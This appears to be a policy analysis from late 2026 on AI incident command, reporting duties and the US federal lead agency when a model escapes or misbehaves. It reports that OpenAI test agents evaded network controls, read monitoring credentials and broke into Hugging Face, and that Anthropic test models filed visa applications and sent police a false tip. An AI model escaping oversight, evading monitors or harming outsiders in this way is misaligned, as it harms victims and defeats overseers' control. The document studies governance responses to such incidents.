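All three companies wrote these frameworks mainly for planned decisions about developing and releasing models, which can take weeks. They are less useful to an engineer looking at an alert, who needs to know whether they may stop a training run without permission and what will happen to them if the alarm is false. The 2025 versions offered little guidance on either point, or on whether an executive who wants to restart the run can overrule the person who stopped it.

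A board's power over the chief executive is also weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that wanted to impose a long halt on an unwilling chief executive would have to expect similar resistance. In the first hours of an incident, the board would probably not have met yet.

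### Outsiders with part of the off switch

A lab rarely owns all the systems its models use. OpenAI's research environment ran partly on a public cloud. During the breach, its agents also used an application on another cloud platform (Modal) and an account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. Each of those firms controlled systems that OpenAI did not. Hugging Face could replace its own credentials and had begun to do so before OpenAI called.

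A cloud provider can disconnect the servers that a lab rents, but this is the least precise way to contain an incident. The provider would often struggle to tell which servers are running a misbehaving agent, and cutting off all of them would take down the lab's products too. Saul's advice leaves the decision tree to the customer, which suggests that Amazon expects the customer to decide what to isolate. A provider might act sooner if an agent attacked the cloud itself. Its contract with the lab presumably determines when it may act, but such contracts are mostly private.

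Most customers use a model on servers that the lab controls, or on a cloud platform under an arrangement with the lab, and they lose access when the model goes offline. A customer with its own copy of the weights can still run the model, and the lab can only warn that customer and ask it to shut the model down. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a section on the responsibilities of providers and consumers of AI systems. Dividing these responsibilities helps only if both sides have agreed on who does what before an incident.

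An incident is probably hardest to contain on classified government systems. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the internet, so a lab's engineers may have no way to switch off a model there remotely, and most of them lack the clearance to see what it is doing. The agency would have to switch it off. If a military unit were relying on the model during an operation, the unit's commander might judge that losing the model was more dangerous than keeping it running. The lab could object, but it might not learn of the decision.

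Victims can also depend on AI companies to investigate an attack. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. In a checklist based on the incident, the security training organisation SANS asks companies whether they could switch to a model they control if their provider refused to process their evidence. A lab's safeguards against hacking could therefore hinder victims who are investigating an attack by a lab's agents.

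### How far company command should go

Speed is the best argument for leaving the company in command at this stage. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first shutdowns, even though they had built the systems. An outside official would have needed longer, and agents work quickly. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated during the breach over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

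The company also knows its own systems best, but that knowledge is of little use if it doesn't reach the person in command, and at OpenAI it didn't. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) think OpenAI's report leaves broader governance questions unanswered. A government commander might not have done better, having to rely on the same staff for the same warnings.

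The main argument against company command is that a lab has a commercial interest in restarting. OpenAI resumed testing two days after its responders found an administrator-level compromise. That looks hasty, but its leaders did not know about the earlier warnings, which explains the decision well enough without commercial pressure. The later pauses were expensive and count in the company's favour, but most came after the breach was public, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. They are therefore weak evidence of what a lab would do about an incident known only to its staff.

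Victims may also have to wait. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, which is about as fast as one could ask, but the intrusion had begun nine days earlier and Hugging Face had found it on its own. Australia's 84-day wait is harder to defend. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. SANS advises companies to plan for a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. That is sensible, but a company must know which vendor is responsible before it can call.

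The argument from speed applies to stopping an agent but hardly to restarting one. A lab's staff should be able to shut down a test without asking anyone outside, because a false alarm does little harm compared with an intrusion. Once the test is off, an outsider usually has time to review what happened before it restarts. Waiting can reduce safety somewhat, since labs use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, but another week would rarely matter much. An outside reviewer on July 7 might also have missed the message board, but with no stake in the schedule, they would have had strong reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the server since May.

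## Telling the government

An outsider can review a restart only after learning that something went wrong. As of December 2026, no US federal law clearly requires a lab to report that its model has broken out, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Some states and the European Union require labs to report certain incidents, and labs have reported others voluntarily.

Reporting an incident informs officials but gives them no authority over the response. When Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications its test model had filed, the department could check its records and perhaps change its online form. It gained no right to switch off the model or to decide when testing resumed. A lab that reports on time has met its duty to report, even if the official who reads the report thinks the lab is handling the incident badly.

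### Who has to report what

The main reporting rules come from lawmakers who had different incidents in mind:

| Rule | What a company must report | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, an authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
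| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from January 2027) | Essentially the same events | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| CIRCIA (federal, not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | No fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena and a court can enforce it |
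| SEC disclosure rule of 2023 (federal) | A cybersecurity incident that matters materially to a listed company's investors | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | SEC enforcement, which can include fines |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
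| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same, with more detail | The AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will also set a 72-hour deadline from the beginning of 2027.

CIRCIA, whose final rule is still pending, comes closest to a general federal duty to report incidents, but Congress wrote it mainly to cover reporting by victims. If a lab's agent breaks into a bank, the bank, as the victim, would file the report. The lab might have nothing to file, although it knows far more about the agent.

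The SEC rule has a similar gap. A listed lab whose model weights were stolen would probably have to tell investors, because the weights are among its most valuable property. The rule is a much poorer fit for an attack by the lab's own agent on someone else's computers. It also doesn't cover private companies, although Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but it still has some control over when they start. The Attorney General can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

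The state fines are small for companies that spend billions on computing. A lab that wanted to hide an incident would probably worry more about the scandal if someone found out than about the fine. The European fine is large enough to matter to any lab.

None of these rules names the Super Intelligence Force as a recipient of reports. If someone quietly stole a model's weights, the first mandatory report might go to the EU, because the Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody has been hurt. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows European regulators to share what they receive with their American counterparts. The US government could therefore learn about an incident at an American lab from European regulators.

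### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count in California

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It probably fell short because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires someone to have been harmed.

Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private files. The intrusion was serious, but nobody was hurt and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion.

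The closest fit is the trigger for deceiving the developer, which doesn't require confirmed harm. It does require that the deception happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded network controls and read credentials for the monitoring tool, but evading a control isn't necessarily deceiving the person who set it up. A prosecutor would also have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk. California's reading of the law seems reasonable, but the law itself is harder to defend because it excluded an escape that ended in a break-in at another company.

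Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have produced a report either. This is especially awkward for SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. The report adds that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

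The European result was different, although the law is not much clearer. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which covers such breaches, so it would have had trouble justifying not reporting the breach.

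LawAI argues that regulators should interpret the European duty in light of its purpose, so that similar incidents do not go unreported. It gives two other examples of this danger: a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Interpreting the duty this way is sensible, but a lab that must quickly decide whether to notify European regulators would be better off with a definition that plainly covers the event.

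GovAI recommends that lawmakers change the definitions so that mandatory reporting covers near-misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would matter most for the escapes of 2026, many of which began in tests. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The European rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, and the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach were too narrow to answer some important questions.

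A broader duty would generate many more reports, and most near-misses will be unimportant. California would need staff who can tell an agent that found an unguarded route to the internet from one that only tried a broken link. The extra work is a reason to keep reports of minor events short, but it does little to justify exempting those events altogether.

### Noticing late and telling late

GovAI notes that the public has learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that rogue agents breached, government evaluators and the labs themselves. Even when a lab discloses an incident, it may do so months later. Two Anthropic incidents from 2026 show where the delays occurred. The dates come mainly from Hoefer and from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

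| Date in 2026 | Visa applications | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| May | A test model submits one application through the State Department's public website | |
| July | | A test model sends the police a false tip about a homicide |
| August | A test model submits 19 more applications | |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the applications | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| Early October | Anthropic tells the State Department on October 8 | Anthropic tells the police |
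| October 9 | Anthropic tells the Super Intelligence Force | Anthropic publishes a report that confirms the incident |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incidents. The first visa application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took one to two weeks to tell the State Department. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took at least two months to notice the tip, and then between a few days and two weeks to tell the police.

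A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. SB 53's 15 days start at discovery, so Anthropic might well have met the deadline in both cases if the incidents had qualified. It would probably have missed a 72-hour deadline for the visas. Neither deadline would have alerted anyone in May, July or August. Starting the deadline at discovery also gives careless labs an advantage over careful ones, because the deadline never starts for a lab that never looks through its logs.

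Shortening the first delay requires better monitoring and records. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. If the State Department had been able to see that the May application came from an Anthropic agent, an official could have called the company that month, and the August applications might never have happened.

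The Philadelphia police's complaint about slow reporting has some merit, even if that part of the delay lasted only a week. A detective could have been following the false tip that week, and Anthropic could have told the police it was false before finishing its investigation.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal was worse in this respect. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, and had known about the breach for roughly a month of that time, judging by Fischer and Presta's account. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

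In the visa and Philadelphia cases, the victim was a public body, so telling the victim also meant telling the government. But when an agent enters a private company's servers, a report to California's Office of Emergency Services does not warn that company. Separate state laws require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, but most of the known rogue attacks exposed no personal data.

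### The statement of October 9

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day. Its leaders said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act quickly to remedy any harm. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation." They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected parties and the public, and to help anyone who had been harmed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

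Unlike SB 53, the statement does not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or give a deadline more precise than "immediately". Curi and colleagues noted that it also left unclear how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face.

The statement doesn't cite a statute either. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier labs, presumably the White House accord that AI executives signed in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called that accord "morally binding". The phrase suggests that a lab could break its promise without breaking the law. The force held its first official meeting six days after the statement and, according to the White House, did not discuss new laws or rules.

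The administration could try to base the duty on existing law, though each option fits badly:

- The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the force, can order companies to file special reports about their business. It could also accuse a lab of deceiving the public if the lab promised to report incidents and then hid one. The first power requires a formal order to each company, and the second works only after the lab has broken its promise.
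- The Defense Production Act gives the president powers to gather information from industry for national defence. The Biden administration invoked it in October 2023 to make developers of very large models report their safety-test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and would have to issue something similar to use the act for incidents.
- Defence contracts can require a company to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Those clauses mainly protect military information on the contractor's systems, so they would not cover a model that filed visa applications.
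- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime, which could give a lab a reason to cooperate. But prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta think this leaves no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

As of December 2026, the statement is best understood as a political demand. It may still work, because a lab that wants government contracts and goodwill in Washington has good reason to comply, and the force can make things difficult for one that doesn't. The demand is least likely to work when an incident is so damaging that the company would rather risk angering the force than disclose it.

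Reporting may become more formal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the federal reporting process, is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). On November 12, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). For now, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA offers voluntary channels for reporting to all three agencies.

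### Candid reports and later lawsuits

A plaintiff's lawyer would also want to read the root-cause analysis requested in the October guidance, so the company's own lawyers may prefer a short, late and vague report.

Legal liability also gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers before releasing a model, and while federal legislation moves slowly, suing is one of the main ways for victims to get redress, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In October the Trump administration embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage companies from keeping good records, even for their own use. Product liability for software may make it harder for companies to gather reports of incidents, according to the AI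 Incident Database, which collects reports of AI harms. It says many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same functions without using the word "incident".

By November the administration was offering companies protection. The Super Intelligence Force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks, according to LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026). The most detailed account, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, comes from the news page of Emergent, a software company. It describes a recommendation that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, because the old enforcement standards might discourage them from sharing information. Emergent gives the wrong date for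 the meeting, so its other details may also be unreliable.

A Reuters report on the same meeting, carried by The Express Tribune, described a narrower discussion, in which the force considered how critical infrastructure providers could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The difference matters because there is a much better case for shielding a hacked power company, which is a victim, than a lab whose agent did the hacking, which is a possible defendant.

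In a memo dated December 7, President Trump directed agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The agencies have yet to make their proposals, so a lab that reported an incident the week of the memo could not count on any new protection.

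An agency's promise not to penalise a lab also binds only that agency. If the Federal Trade Commission agreed not to penalise OpenAI for an incident, Hugging Face could still sue, and so could a state attorney general. Blocking those suits would take legislation. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats, but as of November it was due to expire in December 2026. Before an earlier expiry date, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that losing the protections could change the risks of disclosure. The act was also written for warnings about attackers, so it probably would not protect a lab explaining how its own training had gone wrong.

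CIRCIA offers a more useful model, though companies cannot rely on it until the rule takes effect. Under the statute, a plaintiff cannot use a company's report as evidence in court, but can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots can report their own inadvertent violations to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. If they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

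GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure, and that somebody check that they do and share the lessons across the industry. A safe harbour would be easier to justify if labs qualified only by reporting within days and telling the victim at the same time. It should protect the report but leave the lab responsible for what its model did. Philadelphia could then still sue Anthropic over the false tip, but it would have to prove its case without using the report, from the police department's records, the model's logs and the testimony of the people who ran the test.

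## Finding the federal lead agency

A lab that decides to report an incident has to choose an agency to call. For an ordinary cyberattack, a directive that President Obama signed in July 2016 divides the federal response among the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. That division still makes sense when an outsider steals a model's weights, but much less when the lab's own model causes the harm, because the officials who wrote the directive were thinking of organizations that had been attacked.

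President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 and created the Super Intelligence Force in October. As of December 2026, neither makes clear which agency would lead the response to an escaped model.

### Who does what under PPD-41

Lisa Monaco, then the president's homeland security adviser, said a new White House directive on federal cyber response would help answer a question she heard too often: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

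The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually shortened to PPD-41, divides the work into lines of effort that run at the same time. Suppose a foreign group breaks into a lab's network:

- The FBI leads the threat response. Its agents collect evidence at the lab, try to identify the intruder, and look for other victims and for ways to disrupt the attack.
- CISA leads the asset response. Its specialists offer the lab technical help and work out who else has the same weakness.
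- The Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A centre in that office brings together what the intelligence agencies know about the intruder and identifies what they don't know.
- The lab looks after its own systems, customers and legal obligations. The government "typically will not play a role" in this part, although officials keep track of it.

The agency that leads a line of effort coordinates the agencies working on it. The FBI cannot tell CISA's specialists what to do, and neither agency gains any power over the lab. Crowell & Moring wrote two days after the directive's release that it "does not expand current legal requirements".

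For a significant incident, meaning level 3 or higher on the federal severity scale, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House committees can order one, as can any two agencies that usually take part in cyber policy. The agencies must form one if the incident affects a company on a government list of infrastructure operators whose failure could be catastrophic. A frontier lab may not be on that list, because the 2013 order that created it excludes commercial information technology products.

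Despite its similar name, a coordination group has no equivalent of the operations chief in a wildfire's unified command, who gives orders to every agency's crews. Each agency keeps control of its own staff, and under the directive the group is not meant "to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities." The affected company may be offered a seat but doesn't have to accept it.

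If the agencies disagree, the annex to the White House directive sends the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials from about a dozen departments and agencies. The group can resolve the dispute or pass recommendations up to the National Security Council, which the president chairs. This gives the FBI and CISA a clear way to settle a disagreement, but the directive has no equivalent process for one between the FBI and a lab.

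One of its principles is that federal responders "generally will defer to affected entities" in notifying other companies and the public. This is considerate towards a company that has just suffered a break-in and may not know how bad it is, but it is a poor rule if the company controlling the notifications also built the model that did the damage.

### A ten-year-old plan

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which explains how agencies and companies should apply PPD-41, dates from 2016. In a fact sheet, CISA (2023) said a new version would be out by the end of 2024. That December, CISA instead released a draft with the first proposed changes since the original, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Public comments closed on February 14, 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. No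 final version appears to have followed as of December 2026, so the 2016 plan is presumably still the official one.

The draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), would have kept the same lead agencies and remained voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. It would have brought the plan into use earlier, at severity level 2. It covers only the cyber part of an incident. If hackers opened a dam's gates, CISA and the FBI would handle the hacked computers under this plan, and emergency managers would handle the flood under FEMA's doctrine.

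PPD-41 may be revised or replaced. Before the Trump administration published its cyber strategy in 2026, officials intended to re-examine the directive, including its lead agencies, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. The administration does not appear to have published a replacement, so a lab's lawyer who wants to know which agency leads must still rely on PPD-41.

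### SolarWinds, 2020

A private company, the security firm FireEye, discovered the SolarWinds attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. Somebody had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the updates to get further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

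FireEye published its findings on December 13. That night CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion. Three days later the FBI, CISA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence announced they had formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA. The FBI investigated the intruders, CISA helped organisations find and remove them, and the intelligence office gathered what the agencies knew. In April 2021 President Biden formally blamed Russia and imposed sanctions, and the White House stood the group down a few days later.

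This is close to what PPD-41 describes. But CISA's order applied only to federal agencies, and CISA issued it under a law on the security of government computers, not under the directive. SolarWinds decided when to release repaired versions of Orion, and each private customer decided whether to switch the program off. Microsoft, FireEye and the internet company GoDaddy took over a web address that the malicious code relied on and used it to make many copies of the code shut themselves down. That was probably among the most effective containment measures in the response, and it didn't require a federal commander.

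The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that working with companies made the response more efficient, but that agencies often found it slow and difficult to share information with each other. The slow sharing is more worrying in an incident at a lab, because an AI agent can do a lot in five hours.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had locked the company's business systems but, as far as anyone knew, had not reached the pipeline's controls. Staff shut down all 5,500 miles of the pipeline within little more than an hour in case the attack spread to the controls, and no government official took part in that decision.

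Colonial called the FBI the same day, and the FBI brought in CISA. Four days later, CISA's acting director told the Senate that Colonial had not contacted the agency directly and probably would not have if the FBI hadn't, and that CISA was still waiting for technical details. On May 8, Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, had the company pay a ransom worth about $4.4 million. The FBI has long discouraged such payments, but a White House official called it a private-sector decision.

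By then drivers were beginning to worry about petrol. The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of coordinating the federal response, although PPD-41 does not make that department the lead for any line of effort. The Department of Transportation relaxed the limits on tanker drivers' working hours. Colonial decided to restart the pipeline on May 12. In June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered about half the value of the ransom.

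The White House chose a lead agency in this case to fit the consequences, so a president facing a serious AI incident might pick a department that none of the standing plans mentions. If a rogue agent disrupted payments, for example, the Treasury would be an obvious choice. Within weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA, and by that summer it had also required them to adopt specific protections. It could issue these orders because Congress had given it power over transport security years before, but no agency has comparable legal power over frontier labs.

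### How the five incident types fare

Theft of model weights suits PPD-41 best. The lab is a victim, the FBI can look for the thief, CISA can help fix the security flaw, and the intelligence agencies may know who was behind the theft. But the directive gives nobody the job of judging what the model could do in the thief's hands. Someone also has to try to find where the stolen copy is running, and a newer programme might help with that if the thief belongs to a foreign criminal group. In August 2026 President Trump ordered the National Coordination Center to let vetted security companies disrupt such groups' operations under government supervision, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026).

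A federal agency also leads the response when an outsider misuses a lab's model. If a spy uses the model to break into a power company, the FBI investigates the spy and CISA helps the company. The lab, which is more a witness than a victim, can close the spy's account and hand over records, as an email provider would.

In a case of insider sabotage, the FBI would again lead, since an employee who plants a hidden trigger in a model has probably committed a crime. Finding the employee wouldn't remove the trigger, and CISA's usual help with repairing networks would be of limited use because the damage is inside the model. The lab would have to find the trigger, perhaps with help from CAISI, the government's testing centre, or from the NSA.

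If a lab finds that its model has a dangerous capability, there may be no federal lead agency. CISA could perhaps coordinate the repairs if a model discovers weak cryptography, but PPD-41 doesn't cover a test result showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The lab might call CAISI, the FBI, the Department of Health and Human Services or the White House, and could defend any of these choices.

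Control incidents are the hardest to assign to a lead agency. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed probably weren't a cyber incident, because they compromised no system. The Hugging Face breach clearly was one, and PPD-41 works fairly well from Hugging Face's side, because the company had an intruder that the FBI could investigate and CISA could help with the repairs.

Splitting the response between the FBI and CISA works badly from OpenAI's side. The FBI's threat response includes "developing and executing courses of action to mitigate the immediate threat", which one could read as putting the bureau in charge of stopping the agents. But its investigators couldn't have switched off the agents without OpenAI's help. OpenAI might also have been a suspect, so its lawyers would have had good reason to check every answer. Meanwhile, CISA would have needed OpenAI to explain quickly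 and frankly what its agents were doing.

PPD-41 doesn't define an "affected entity" either. Hugging Face obviously was one, but OpenAI could have claimed to be one too, because its agents had also taken over part of its own research systems. Officials who accepted that claim would generally have let OpenAI decide when to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI called promptly once it found the stolen credentials, so the rule would probably have done little harm in this case. With a less forthcoming company, officials could know about a break-in and feel bound to wait while the victim remained unaware of it.

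### What Executive Order 14409 adds

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months before its main deadlines. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text with comments from researchers. The order deals mainly with models about to be released, but it also gives several agencies jobs that would matter in an incident.

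The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must together set up a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, the Treasury also forms a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check software flaws and decide which to repair first. CISA issues binding directives to civilian agencies on defending their own systems.

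None of this gives the government power over labs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. They add that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to federal security resources. This gives labs a reason to take part, but it would be unlikely to stop one determined to release a model.

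Suppose the government's testers conclude in week four that a model could shut down hospital networks, and the lab disagrees. Nobody clearly has the final say, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it should expect legal and financial trouble. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that the order also doesn't settle what happens if the two sides disagree about whether a model is covered in the first place.

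The order also does not cover many of the models that have caused trouble. James Sanders of CNAS points out that it applies only to models a company plans to release. The research models that broke into Hugging Face were never meant for release, so it would not have covered them. It also covers only cyber risks, so the biological case remains as it was under PPD-41.

Another CNAS researcher, Daniel Remler, called the arrangement a "three-headed hydra" and found it mysterious that CAISSI, then still called CAISI, was not at least a joint lead. His objection seems right, because CAISSI has experience testing frontier models, while the Treasury mainly knows about risks to banks. The case for the NSA is better because it knows a lot about hacking, although Remler thinks giving an intelligence agency a central role may send the wrong message to allies.

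Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, the Brennan Center reports, apparently after another company warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. The order had given Commerce only a consulting role in designing the tests, which didn't yet exist, so a lab relying on the order to identify the agency most likely to intervene would have picked the wrong one.

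### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, all of whom already hold other government posts. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force answers to President Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and has no budget and no authority from Congress.

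The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, 2026, and has 120 days from then, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could well include who responds to an escaped model, but the study is still under way and can't help a lab that has an incident this month.

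Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September. The accord is a one-page voluntary pledge with no penalties or timetable. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, Stan reports. That matters in an incident because both run large clouds on which other firms train and use AI models, and a cloud provider may be the only party besides the lab that can cut off a model.

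Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and American finance has long had bodies of this kind. The one that supervises stockbrokers can fine its members and bar them from the business because federal law requires brokers to join and the commission oversees it. An AI version that rested on a one-page pledge could do little to a lab that decided to leave. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, is more hopeful, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the industry collaborates with the government and others.

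Michael, who is designing the reporting system for labs, has the task closest to incident response. He will have to decide who receives a report overnight, and whether that person must pass it to the FBI and CISA. PPD-41 already requires the first agency that learns of a cyber incident to alert the others quickly. Extending that rule to control incidents would make sense, so that a lab needs to make only one call.

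The Force's October 9 demand for immediate disclosure showed that it wants to be among the first to hear of an incident. A lab's lawyers may not want to call it first. Ferguson, who leads the Force, also runs the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over agents that had escaped from tests. A lab that tells the Force about an escape is therefore also telling Ferguson, who may use the information against it. Separating his two roles would require a written rule about what the FTC may do with incident reports, or a different leader for that part of the Force's work.

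### What each body can order

Most of these bodies can coordinate, test or advise. Few can give a lab an order:

| Body | Its part in an AI incident | Can it give a lab an order? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates possible crimes | Rarely without a court's approval |
| CISA | Helps victims and warns others | No; its binding directives cover federal civilian agencies |
| Director of National Intelligence | Gathers intelligence on the attacker; chairs the Super Intelligence Force | No |
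| Cyber Unified Coordination Group | Brings the agencies together | No |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered" under the June order; advises on security | No |
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws | Not under the June order |
| Commerce Department | Houses CAISSI; controls exports | Yes, within export-control law |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies | No, though the FTC, which one of its leaders chairs, can demand information |

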